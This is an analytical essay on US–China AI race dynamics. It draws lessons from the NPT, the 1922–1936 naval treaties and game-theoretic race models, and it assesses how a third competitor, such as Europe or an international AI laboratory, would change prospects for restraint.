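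India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea did, and its case shows how both sides can fail to uphold an exchange. In 1994, it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel and two power reactors. The reactors fell behind schedule, American intelligence discovered a secret programme to enrich uranium, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003.

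Stafford and Trager think the wider record supports their argument. Around 40 countries have been capable of building nuclear weapons, but only nine had them when the paper appeared in 2022. They believe civilian help mattered in persuading Egypt and Ukraine, among others, to do without them. But Ukraine is an uncomfortable example, because in the 1990s it gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory and received security assurances that Russia later broke by invading. Ukraine had no practical way to take back its concession, so its case supports the paper's logic more than its optimism.

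The IAEA has often failed to catch cheats. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, examines four prominent cases of illicit nuclear activity and finds that the agency detected violations in only one, North Korea. He also points to a conflict between the agency's jobs of promoting nuclear power and policing it. An AI agency that both handed out technology and investigated the recipients would have the same conflict.

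### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

Nuclear reactors and nuclear weapons draw on some of the same knowledge, so the treaty's reward could also help a state break it. Stafford and Trager cite studies in which states that received civilian help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually acquire them. Trager notes that critics blame the regime for weapons programmes that would not otherwise have existed.

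It is hard to tell from these studies whether civilian nuclear help leads governments to seek weapons, because a government that already wants a bomb has an extra reason to ask for reactors. One of the studies also found that members of the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, most major suppliers made their help conditional on non-proliferation commitments, and another study found that this persuaded some states to join the treaty. The evidence supports conditional help more than unconditional help.

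Scholars also disagree about whether the treaty was a bargain at all. Dane Swango argues that the United States was not committed to helping members when it ratified the treaty, and that it was willing to help some states outside it. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise was still essential to winning over the non-nuclear states. Their reply convincingly explains why those states signed, but Swango's point makes the treaty a weaker test of the model, because the model assumes that a laggard gets technology only if it stays out of the race.

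The superpowers' own history is less encouraging. In 1946, the Soviet Union was the laggard and rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, as an attempt to preserve American dominance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports Boudreaux and colleagues' argument that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading further. China today has more in common with the Soviet Union of 1946 than with most of the states that later gave up the bomb.

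### What stands in the way now

The most obvious objection to sharing is that it speeds up the laggard. In the model, the leader passes on one old discovery for each new one, so the laggard never gets closer. But real knowledge does not come in equal units, and an old method might be what a laggard needs to solve a different problem. In Gan's main example, about four fifths of the laggard's initial speed already comes from learning from the leader. If the leader later paused, a laggard that had received more help would catch up sooner.

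Helping a laggard catch up could also lead it to use a risky technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses such a technology only if it catches up with the leader.

A second difficulty is deciding what to share, because, as Vaynman and Volpe argue, civilian and military AI are often the same thing. One general-purpose model can help design a drug, write software and plan a cyberattack. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but no similar measurement shows what a country will do with a better training method.

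The political obstacle is even larger, because the leader does not want to share its lead. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) observe in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that export controls mainly limit the spread of advanced chips. Trump administration officials wanted to promote American AI abroad, but to counter the influence of rivals. The US government has since loosened some of its controls on chip sales to China. These sales also differ from the exchange in the model, because they do not require China to give up any line of research.

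American plans that borrow from the nuclear regime may not involve sharing with China. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines the measures in its title with a US-led project among allies, to which chipmakers might sell their most advanced chips first. In the model, a leader does not share when it thinks the laggard is too far behind to win, and Washington may believe this about China.

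### Sharing benefits but not the most dangerous capabilities

Several recent proposals try to reduce the danger by sharing what AI produces instead of how to build it. Dennis and colleagues distinguish three options: sharing resources (such as computing power, data and training methods), access to finished systems, or money (for instance from company profits or taxes). A government could make any of these conditional on following safety rules. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that such benefits could persuade states behind the frontier to sign an agreement, and discusses a joint research laboratory. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues argue in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (2025) that AI governance still lacks systematic ways to share benefits, and they try to balance wider access against safety.

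Access through an online service is probably the easiest benefit to control. The leader keeps the model on its own computers, where it can watch for misuse and refuse dangerous requests, and the laggard learns little that would help it resume racing. This makes access safer for the leader than sharing knowledge. But the leader can cut the service off whenever it likes, so the laggard has less reason to believe that the benefits will continue. Stafford and Trager therefore class this kind of access with payments.

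Most of these proposals are also meant mainly for low- and middle-income countries, whereas Dennis and colleagues count China with the United States among the states at the frontier. A cheap medical model might win a poorer country's support for safety rules, but it is unlikely to persuade Beijing to abandon its own frontier research.

Sharing safety methods is more plausible between rivals. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) uses this as an example of a leader sharing technology in its own interest. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a state could do the same with methods for keeping AI under control. This would signal that the state wanted to avoid a race,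 and other states would probably adopt methods that worked. Sharing them would not keep a laggard out of the race, because the leader would want its rival's systems to be safe whether or not the rival held back. It could still support a pause, which in Gan's model lasts longer when both countries do the same safety research. Some methods would be risky to share, though, because techniques that make a model follow instructions more reliably also make it more useful.

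States could also agree to share the benefits of existing AI without developing anything more capable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises this possibility, but lists as an open question what other states could do if a party with sole control of AI development broke its word. In the exchange that Stafford and Trager model, the laggard can respond to a broken promise only while it is still able to race.

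A shared body could help keep that answer available. Stafford and Trager suggest the leader might hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular advances on a schedule. The leader could deposit each package with the body some months in advance, after both sides had agreed on what to leave out. The body would release it on the due date unless inspectors had found a breach. If the leader refused to deposit the next package, the laggard would find out while it was still due to receive the previous one.

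## How a third competitor changes the bargain

An exchange or a pause between the United States and China binds only those two. A third state, or a bloc such as the European Union, could overtake both while they kept their promises to each other. The two countries would then have to bring it into the agreement, restrain it from outside or start racing again.

### Four ways into the race

Methods spread most easily, because researchers publish papers, change jobs and work with colleagues abroad. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) finds that France, Canada, Italy and Japan, among others, are integrating with both American and Chinese AI research. These countries can learn from both the United States and China even if those two stop learning from each other.

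A state can also download an open model, whose developer has published its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) so that anyone can run or modify it. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. The gap in dangerous skills may be wider. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a British and American government test of Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, on 41 software vulnerabilities. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the most capable closed models did so for 20 of the vulnerabilities on average. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary users would get less from those models.

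A state that downloads a model still needs chips to build a better one, and it can buy them. The French company Mistral announced its largest model, Large 4, in October 2026. According to Qubit's *Megérkezett a Le Chonk, vagyis a Dagi, az EU legjobb AI-modellje* (2026), Mistral trained it from scratch in two months on about 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres. A Mistral executive said that Chinese competitors use two to three times as much computing power.

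Finally, an outsider could catch up while the two leaders pause. In Gan's main example, a laggard 10 units behind catches up with a paused leader in 12 months. His formula gives 16 months for an outsider 20 units behind. Doubling the gap adds only about four months because the outsider has more to copy. If its own research were also half as fast, it would need 21 months. These times leave out growth in the outsider's computing power, which would shorten them.

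### Who could do it in 2026

Mistral's Large 4 is the best model from outside the United States and China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. It scored 38 on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, while at least five Chinese open models scored between 39 and 46. Chinese models have trailed American ones by between four and 14 months since 2023, on Epoch AI's measure, so Europe's best developer is behind those of both countries.

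*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) sets the frontier at 10²⁶ computing operations in training, a threshold taken from a Californian law. It places Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere below that threshold as of 30 July 2026. Mistral's Large 4 came later, but a two-month training run on 4,000 chips would probably still fall well short.

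Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, and that keeping up with the leaders becomes two to three and a half times as expensive every year. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) counts 35.3 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity planned in the United States by 2030, 2.5 in China and 1.4 in Britain. The study includes only plans that developers disclose, so the Chinese figure is probably far too low, and a third competitor could also build up capacity unnoticed.

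Other states now have a stronger motive to compete. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everybody, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. Constantin (2026) reports in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* that by October the head of the German translation company DeepL was saying "We need our own models", and Mistral's chief executive warned that Europe would get "leftovers" if it gave up. Both men have a commercial interest in saying this because they sell AI, but the June order supports their argument.

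Woodward and Rogoyski think that almost no state can train models at the leaders' pace, and they suggest that regions pool their resources. Based on evidence from 2026, Europe is the state or bloc most likely to become the third competitor, but either the leaders would have to pause or Europe would have to make a much larger common effort. An international AI project could also become the third competitor.

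### Is the two-country frame a mistake?

Rendall and colleagues assume the racers would be the United States and China, as do most of the models above. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, thinks this assumption is wrong. He and his colleagues analysed 1,041 policy documents from international bodies including the United Nations, the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. The bodies agreed on aims, such as letting people contest decisions that AI makes about them, and differed over methods. They did not split between American and Chinese camps, as the team had expected them to. Turbov concludes that states can gain influence by hosting talks and setting early precedents, whether or not they build the best AI models.

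Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, accepts that the two countries are in a race but wants other countries to restrain it. He thinks both governments put their own advantage ahead of safety, so countries such as Britain, Japan and Canada should build the institutions, perhaps modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that a focus on great powers hides the danger of smaller wars, which can speed up military competition between great powers by showing what AI can do on a battlefield.

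Turbov's evidence covers how governments use and regulate AI, with little on how fast anyone trains it. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions in the 20 jurisdictions they studied were in binding law. Outside the European Union, none of these jurisdictions requires developers to have their models evaluated. The middle powers cannot yet set the pace, so it is still fair to describe the frontier as a two-country race. That description does more harm in a treaty, because negotiators who assume there will only ever be two racers will write no rules for a third.

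### What an extra racer does to safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents the best-known model of a race with any number of competitors. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

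Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much skill matters. When μ is large, differences in skill usually decide the race, and cutting corners gains little.

How far teams cut corners also depends on what they know:

- If teams know nobody's capability, including their own, they all choose the safety level μ/(en), or full safety if this is more than 1.
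- If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses x/(en − e + 1), again up to full safety. Weak teams therefore take the largest risks.
- If everyone's capability is public, the leading team wins and chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by *e*. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, its safety level is 0.4, which means a 60 per cent chance of disaster. At that level the second team no longer gains by cutting its own safety to win.

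The formulas give these chances of disaster at an enmity of 0.5.

| Importance of skill (μ) | What teams know | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% |
| 1 | Their own | 56% | 63% |
| 1 | Everyone's | 42% | 53% |
| 4 | Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | Their own | 4.7% | 3.1% |
| 4 | Everyone's | 12% | 17% |

A third team usually makes a disaster more likely, but there are two exceptions when capability matters a great deal. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a third team makes no difference, because no team skimps on safety in either case. If each team knows only its own capability, a third team lowers the risk, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team is less likely to beat two others than one.

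The row in which everyone's capability is public is probably the closest to AI, because governments can see much of what their rivals' released models can do. In that case, an extra team always raises the risk because it makes a close second place more likely. But only the gap between the top two teams matters, so a European developer well behind the Chinese ones would hardly change how much safety an American leader gave up, while one that drew level with them could.

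Armstrong and colleagues' model in *Racing to the Precipice* also implies that openness is dangerous, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that disclosure helps competitors hold back. The conclusions differ because the teams in Armstrong's model play once and cannot make an agreement, so they use information only to judge how many corners to cut. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy could hinder the trust an agreement needs. A shared body could avoid part of this conflict by reporting whether each state had kept to a limit without publishing how capable its best system was.

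### How much the future must matter to three states

A third state also changes how patient the others must be. In a three-state version of the earlier prize example, whose numbers are illustrative, the states split the prize three ways if all of them race or none does. The prize is still 4, the harm is still 1 per racer, and the threat is still permanent racing.

| | Two states | Three states, all members | Two members, a third racing outside |
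|---|---|---|---|
| Members all hold back (C) | 2 | 1.33 | −1 |
| One member races (T) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Everyone races (R) | 0 | −1.67 | −1.67 |
| Lowest weight on the future that sustains restraint | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The last row again comes from (T − C)/(T − R). When all three join, restraint gives each a smaller share of the prize, so cheating is more tempting. But a general race is also worse, and the two effects nearly cancel.

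A third state that races outside the agreement makes restraint much harder to sustain. It takes the whole prize and gets 3, while each member gets −1. A member that also raced would share the prize and get 0. The members still do better by holding back together than if all three states raced, but only by 0.67 a round, so they have little to lose by cheating.

The result changes if there is no fixed prize. Suppose each racer gains 3, whatever the others do, and again imposes a fixed cost on every state, including itself, now 2. Mutual restraint is worth 0 and racing alone is worth 1. With two states, mutual racing gives each 3 − 4 = −1, and restraint requires a weight of at least 0.50. With three, it gives each 3 − 6 = −3, and the requirement falls to 0.25. The third state makes restraint easier here because it takes nothing from the others while all three hold back, and it makes mutual racing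 much worse if restraint collapses. If the third state races outside the agreement, the other two still need a weight of 0.50, the same as if they were the only states.

AI partly resembles both games. Only one state can be strongest, so that prize is fixed, but a new medicine in one country doesn't leave less medicine for another. The harm may not grow steadily with each new racer. If one uncontrolled system is enough for a catastrophe, a third racer adds less danger than the first, so fear of collapse gives three states less reason to cooperate than the second example suggests.

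### When punishment hits the innocent

A return to racing punishes the state that cheated, but with three states rather than two, it also punishes one that did nothing wrong. In the prize example, suppose that one state cheats, another responds by racing and the third holds back. The two racers get 0 each and the third gets −2. The third state would do slightly better by racing too, so one breach can lead all three to race.

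At a weight of 0.9, an innocent state loses 5.1 when every state races for two rounds, compared with 3.4 in the two-state game. False alarms also become more frequent. If each state has a 5 per cent chance per round of being falsely accused, the chance that at least one is falsely accused is just under 10 per cent with two states and about 14 per cent with three.

A shared body's verdict could keep the third state from mistaking the response for a new breach. Better still, the two honest states could penalise the cheater without racing themselves, if they had a way to do so. In the example, a penalty of more than 1.67 would remove the whole gain from cheating, and the only burden on the honest states would be the effort of imposing it.

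### Two against one

A third state makes coalitions possible, because any two can side against the other. Suppose three states divide 12 units of computing power by majority vote. An equal split gives each of them 4, but two can vote themselves 6 each and leave the other with nothing. The excluded state can then offer one of them 7 and keep 5. For every possible split, there is another that two of the three states prefer, so a state that accepts limits must worry that a new coalition will later change the terms.

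Two states could also abandon restraint and build together. In the prize example, a joint project that did as much harm as a single racer would give each partner 2 − 1 = 1, less than the 1.33 from three-way restraint. If the partners thought the project would do less than two thirds as much harm, they would expect to gain by excluding the third state, provided that state did not respond by racing. So even sincere progress on safety could tempt two states to break a three-way agreement.

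### The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington that capped the total tonnage of their battleships and battlecruisers. The Americans and the British could have 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The treaty also stopped most new construction of these ships for ten years.

Japan's navy had wanted seven tenths of the American tonnage but got six tenths. American codebreakers had read Tokyo's cables and knew that Japan would give way. In return for Japan accepting the lower ratio, the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen their bases on most of their islands in the western Pacific, where Japan's smaller fleet would be close to home. But Britain also gave up its alliance with Japan, as Washington wanted. The tonnage ratio of the three largest navies, American,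 British and Japanese, was now 5:5:3, and many Japanese officers counted the first two together as ten tons against Japan's three.

A treaty signed in London in 1930 extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy stayed out of these limits because Italy demanded parity with France and France refused. The drafters therefore included Article 21, which let any of the three countries that accepted the limits respond to an outsider without ending restraint among the three. If an outsider's construction threatened one of them, that country could build more after giving its reasons, and the other two could then increase their own tonnage in proportion.

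Japan, one of the arrangement's own members, brought it to an end. In 1934 it demanded limits equal to those of the United States and Britain, and both refused. That December, Japan gave two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. Under the treaty's terms, notice from one state ended it for all five. Japan walked out of the next conference in January 1936, and the limits on total tonnage lapsed at the end of that year.

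A different ratio might not have saved the treaties. Japan had invaded Manchuria in 1931 and left the League of Nations, and its military had gained great influence over its government. Downs and colleagues recount that Japan had also been secretly breaking the Washington treaty. Still, the limits on the largest ships lasted nearly 15 years among five rivals. Two weaknesses seem relevant to AI. Japan came to resent its fixed, smaller share as it grew stronger, and the whole agreement ended when one country left.

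Britain made matters worse in June 1935 by agreeing separately with Germany, a newcomer, that the German fleet could grow to 35 per cent of the size of the British one. France had not consented and was angry. If members leave entry terms unsettled until a newcomer appears, the member that fears it most may make a private deal with it.

### Three nuclear powers in 2026

New START, the last treaty on US and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. It limited how many long-range warheads each country could deploy and allowed each up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. President Trump wanted a replacement that included China. After Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House called for three-way talks, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Trump calls for trilateral U.S.-Russia-China negotiations after Xi visit* (2026).

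Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, reports estimates that China has more than 600 nuclear warheads and that Russia and the United States have more than 5,000 each. This gap makes a three-way agreement harder, and so do the countries' different rivals. Evgeny Buzhinsky, who used to run the Russian defence ministry's treaty office, told Averre (2026), in *Trump’s Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem*, that Russia arms against the United States, Britain and France, the United States against Russia and China, and China against the United States and India. He argues that if China joins an agreement, Britain, France, India and Pakistan should too. American planners, meanwhile, worry that Russia and China could act together.

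Two rivals can both accept having equal numbers of warheads. But suppose the United States wants as many as Russia and China combined, and Russia wants as many as the United States. No set of numbers satisfies both unless China has none. States need not count this way, and China has long relied on a much smaller force. But the more a government focuses on matching its rivals, the harder it is to agree on a three-way limit.

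Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Trump says deal on denuclearisation ‘hard to do psychologically’* reports that Putin said afterwards that compliance with the decisions would not be compulsory.

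Accounts differ on whether China has softened its position. Kang writes that Beijing still insists on large American and Russian cuts before it will accept limits. The Arms Control Association notes that Xi's statement before the meeting did not repeat this demand. But Trump told Fox News that same morning that China responds to his requests by asking for an American cut of 2,000 weapons, so China is probably still making the demand in private.

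Three members also have three relationships that can break down. China declined to continue nuclear talks with the United States after a meeting in November 2023, in protest at arms transfers to Taiwan, and the United States ended its dialogue with Russia after Russia invaded Ukraine. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, suggested before the summit that the three leaders might agree to pursue disarmament talks without ceilings or timetables. The Shenzhen statement did not include even that. Xi proposed a crisis channel among the three, which may be easier to agree on because it doesn't fix any country's rank.

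A three-way AI agreement could face an objection similar to Buzhinsky's. If Europe became the third competitor, Beijing might count it as an ally on the American side, just as Moscow counts Britain and France. Washington and Brussels might each insist they were independent, but China would have little reason to accept equal limits for all three if it expected the other two to share what they built.

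### Planning for a newcomer

The United States and China could agree on terms for a third competitor before one arrives. An entry clause would specify when they must invite the newcomer, what limits it would have to accept and what happens if it refuses.

The clause needs a threshold, for example a training run above 10²⁶ operations. If the threshold is too low, a dozen states will qualify, each with its own demands, and some may build up their AI just to earn a seat. If it is too high, the newcomer will have nearly caught up before anyone talks to it. As methods improve, developers need less computing power for the same capability, so the threshold would have to fall. The outsider that catches up with the paused leaders in 16 months leaves only four months to spare if negotiations over its entry take a year.

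The naval record supports giving a newcomer the same limit as everyone else, with a fixed date for reviewing it. An equal limit is easier to set for AI than for warships, because the same ceiling on each training run can apply to three states with AI industries of very different sizes. The ceiling wouldn't make them equal, since the state with more chips could train more models below it. The agreement should also continue for the remaining members if one leaves.

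A newcomer may refuse to join, because in the prize example it gets 3 by racing outside and only 1.33 as a member. The members could threaten to abandon restraint altogether, but this would lower their payoffs from −1 to −1.67, so the newcomer might not believe them. A rule like Article 21 is more credible. It would let the members, after giving notice, raise their ceiling by a stated amount while the outsider stayed above it, and lower it again if the outsider joined.

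The members could also jointly pressure the outsider to join. In the example, it gains from joining only if the pressure lowers its payoff from staying out by more than 1.67 a round. They could apply this pressure through the supply of chips. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that a single firm does close to 90 per cent of the advanced packaging that AI chips require. He also finds that a higher price for such an input barely changes the cost of the final product. A special tax on chips would therefore achieve little, and the members would have to cut off the supply.

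An outsider that lost access to American chips could hardly replace them with Chinese ones. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But it finds trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia, so some American chips would still reach the outsider. Chips already delivered would also keep running. Pressure also requires both leaders to take part. Washington may not want to cut off its European allies, and Beijing may welcome a competitor that makes Europe less dependent on the United States.

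Refusing chips to a country without offering it anything could make it want its own models more, as the American order of June 2026 seems to have done in Europe. The members would do better to combine the threat with an offer of access to their systems and a vote in the shared body. That body could apply the same published threshold to everyone and let the newcomer contest a finding before the members cut off its chips.

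## How an international AI project could become the third competitor

The newcomer could also be an institution. Some proposals for an international AI body describe an office that sets limits and checks whether states keep to them, like the joint office in the 90-day example. Such an office would have no models of its own, so it could not race. Other proposals describe a laboratory where several governments build frontier AI together. That laboratory could use its data centres and researchers to race, even if its founders never meant it to.

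An international AI laboratory could end the race or add to it, depending on who joins. If the United States and China both moved their frontier work into it and banned such work elsewhere, one developer would replace two. If only the United States joined, there would still be two sides, with the American one larger than before. If both stayed out, the laboratory would become a third competitor.

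Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, discusses joint AI projects modelled on CERN in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). He points out that founding one would not remove the existing companies or stop powerful countries from wanting their own projects. Ending the competition would also require all the capable states to sign a binding agreement to give up their separate efforts, and he very much doubted that they had the political will. His historical example is Intelsat, the Washington-based consortium that governments formed to build a global satellite network. The Soviet Union and other socialist countries responded with a rival network, Intersputnik. Two crash programmes to build superintelligence are less likely than two satellite networks to coexist harmlessly.

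### Four designs

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes an "Intelsat for AGI", in which governments buy shares and vote according to how many they own. MacAskill expects many of the details to be wrong. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wants companies and countries to merge their frontier work in stages, and calls the result a "CERN for AI" in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*.

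The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, uses the same name for its proposed European laboratory. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024) introduced the proposal, and *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) worked it out in detail. Bostrom's proposal, Open Global Investment, would leave development to companies but let people and governments everywhere buy shares in them.

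| | Intelsat for AGI | Merged CERN for AI | European CERN for AI | Open Global Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First members** | United States and eight allies | United States and close partners, later everyone | EU and neighbouring states, Britain, Switzerland, Canada | Investors from any country |
| **Control** | United States has 52% of the votes; major decisions need two thirds | Mostly undecided, with wide public input | Board of member governments | Shareholders, under the host country's laws |
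| **Funding** | Members buy shares | Governments and companies pool resources | €30–35 billion over three years, from the EU, members and companies | Private and state investors |
| **Computing power** | Data centres in the founding states, half of it in the United States | Companies contribute a growing share of theirs | One to five large campuses | The companies' own |
| **China** | May join, but not as a founder | Should join once security is good enough | No full membership for rivals | May buy shares, perhaps up to 20% |
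| **Place at the frontier** | Far ahead | Ahead, in time | At the frontier "one day" | Far ahead if there is one company |

MacAskill wants the project to be decisively ahead, with training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. He admits this would speed up AI development, but accepts it because a project with a long lead could stop for months at dangerous moments. Brundage favours a merger for much the same reason.

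*Racing to the Precipice* gives this argument some support. In the earlier example of a leader with a 60 per cent chance of causing a disaster, doubling its lead cuts that chance to 20 per cent. But the losing teams in that model cannot respond to falling behind, whereas China could attack the project, steal its models or put far more money into its own AI. MacAskill lists "racing or conflict" as a risk of his design, because it is less likely to include China than a project led by the United Nations.

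MacAskill's plan offers outside states that stop training frontier models cheap but limited access to the project's AI, a promise that the AI would not be used to violate their sovereignty, and some of the project's shares. States that refused would lose all AI-related trade. He would reserve 10 per cent of the shares for states that comply, half divided equally and half by population. If every country qualified, China would receive about 0.9 per cent of all shares. It could buy more, but the founders would still hold 67 per cent. China seems unlikely to give up its frontier research for that, especially since the members could later cut off its access.

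The European designers are less ambitious about leading. Juijn and colleagues recommend neglected approaches that might produce more trustworthy AI, rather than trying to beat American companies with the same methods. Petropoulos and colleagues want a laboratory that could eventually advance the state of the art. They hope its safety standards would start a "race to the top", but also worry that Europe will fall further behind the United States and China.

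Bostrom takes no side on whether there should be one leading company or several. He doubts that shares would persuade America's rivals to abandon their own projects, since a state may not want to depend on foreign AI even if it trusts the owners. Shares might make rivals hurry slightly less. He thinks shares could be the deciding factor if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing carried an extreme risk.

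### The argument that it would create a three-way race

An international project would turn a two-way race into a three-way one if four things were true:

1. It reaches the frontier, or gets close enough to worry the leaders.
2. It is independent of both the United States and China.
3. Both of them treat it as a rival.
4. It cannot credibly promise to slow down.

If all four hold, the project could make a US–China agreement much harder to sustain, like the outside racer in the prize example.

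### What Europe can afford

Europe offers the best test of the first premise because its countries have already agreed to set up a European Future AI Lab for frontier models, partly to rely less on American and Chinese providers. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion and the start of operations in the second quarter of 2027.

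This is a small fraction of what the think tank had in mind. In 2024, Juijn and colleagues calculated that a laboratory able to compete with the leading companies by 2026 would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, at a total cost of €31.5 billion over three years. At those prices, €1 billion would pay for about 6,300 superchips and the buildings, power and staff needed to run them.

The cost of competing has also risen since then. At the growth rate Woodward and Rogoyski report, matching the leaders in 2028 would cost four to twelve times as much as in 2026, or very roughly €125 billion to €385 billion. Forethought projects an even steeper rise, with the largest training run costing $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue.

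Europe is also spreading its money over several projects. In June 2026 the European Commission chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open model in all 24 official EU languages. Pala (2026), in *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*, quotes the commissioner Henna Virkkunen as saying it will show that "we can match the best". The competition called for a model with more than 400 billion parameters, but a model that large can still be well behind the frontier.

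The EU has 19 "AI factories", which give researchers and start-ups access to supercomputers. Its call for interest in much larger "gigafactories" drew proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries, according to The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules*. The EU will not build on all of these sites, but every government has a reason to want one. Juijn and colleagues warned against spreading chips across many sites, because chips that are far apart train a model less efficiently.

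Some Europeans want to go much further. Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special representative for industrial AI, has proposed raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15 per cent by 2030. StartupCafe's *UE analizează simplificarea normelor AI și alte propuneri* adds that the Commission will review progress in March 2027. Stanciuc's *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* (2026) reports that an independent group, which includes the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion and the former commissioner Margrethe Vestager, chose the same target. The group's document, *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), is not an EU plan and has no EU funding.

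Europe alone would then need a larger share of capacity than all the countries outside the United States and China now have together. Much of this capacity might never be used to train a frontier model, since Snabe's priorities are sectors such as health care, farming and manufacturing. In November 2026 an EU envoy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the two leaders (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026), but the money committed so far does not fit that timetable.

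The first premise is therefore weak while the leaders keep going at full speed, but much stronger if they pause and give outsiders time to catch up. This means a successful agreement between the United States and China would make a third competitor more likely.

### Independence and rivalry

Most of the designs don't satisfy the second premise. MacAskill's project would give the United States a majority of the votes, so the Chinese government would see it as a better-funded American effort. Brundage wants the United States to lead his project from the start, and Bostrom's main example is an American company that the US government could order to stop.

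The European laboratory would make its own decisions, but it would probably depend on American chips. Juijn and colleagues based their budget on Nvidia hardware. The US government could hold the laboratory back by blocking further chip sales.

How much the United States and China treated an international project as a rival would depend partly on what it did with its results. If it published its models, as Domyn's consortium plans to do, both countries could use what it had learned, and neither would fall behind because of it. Publishing would also help every other competitor that was behind. Petropoulos and colleagues would reserve the most sensitive models for full members. This would protect the models from theft but give the United States and China more reason to fear what the laboratory was doing.

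### A ceiling, a speciality or a bargaining chip

The fourth premise is plausible for a laboratory that starts behind. Governments that have spent tens of billions of euros to reduce their dependence on foreign AI will want results, and they have no lead to give up in exchange for safety. Even a leading project can slow down only so much, and Brundage notes that the limit depends on how many developers remain outside it and how capable they are.

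The project's founding treaty could forbid it to train anything more capable than the best model that an American or Chinese developer has already released. Europe would give up little by accepting this limit today, because it is still well below that level. Accepting it would be harder in a few years if Europe had a laboratory about to overtake the leaders.

Other countries would trust the ceiling more if they could enforce it. Bostrom describes data centres that run only while enough countries keep sending them coded messages. He meant this to protect foreign shareholders from an American seizure, but it could also enforce a ceiling. Suppose the United States, China and three European states each sent messages, and the laboratory needed four of the five to keep running. The United States and China could then stop it together, but neither could do so alone.

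The danger of shared keys is that a holder could stop the project for the wrong reason. Brundage warns that a member with a secret AI project could use its vote to slow the joint one and gain time to catch up. He suggests leaving some decisions to people chosen at random, who have no stake in a rival project. Many Europeans would probably reject shared keys anyway, since the purpose of a European laboratory is to depend less on the two powers.

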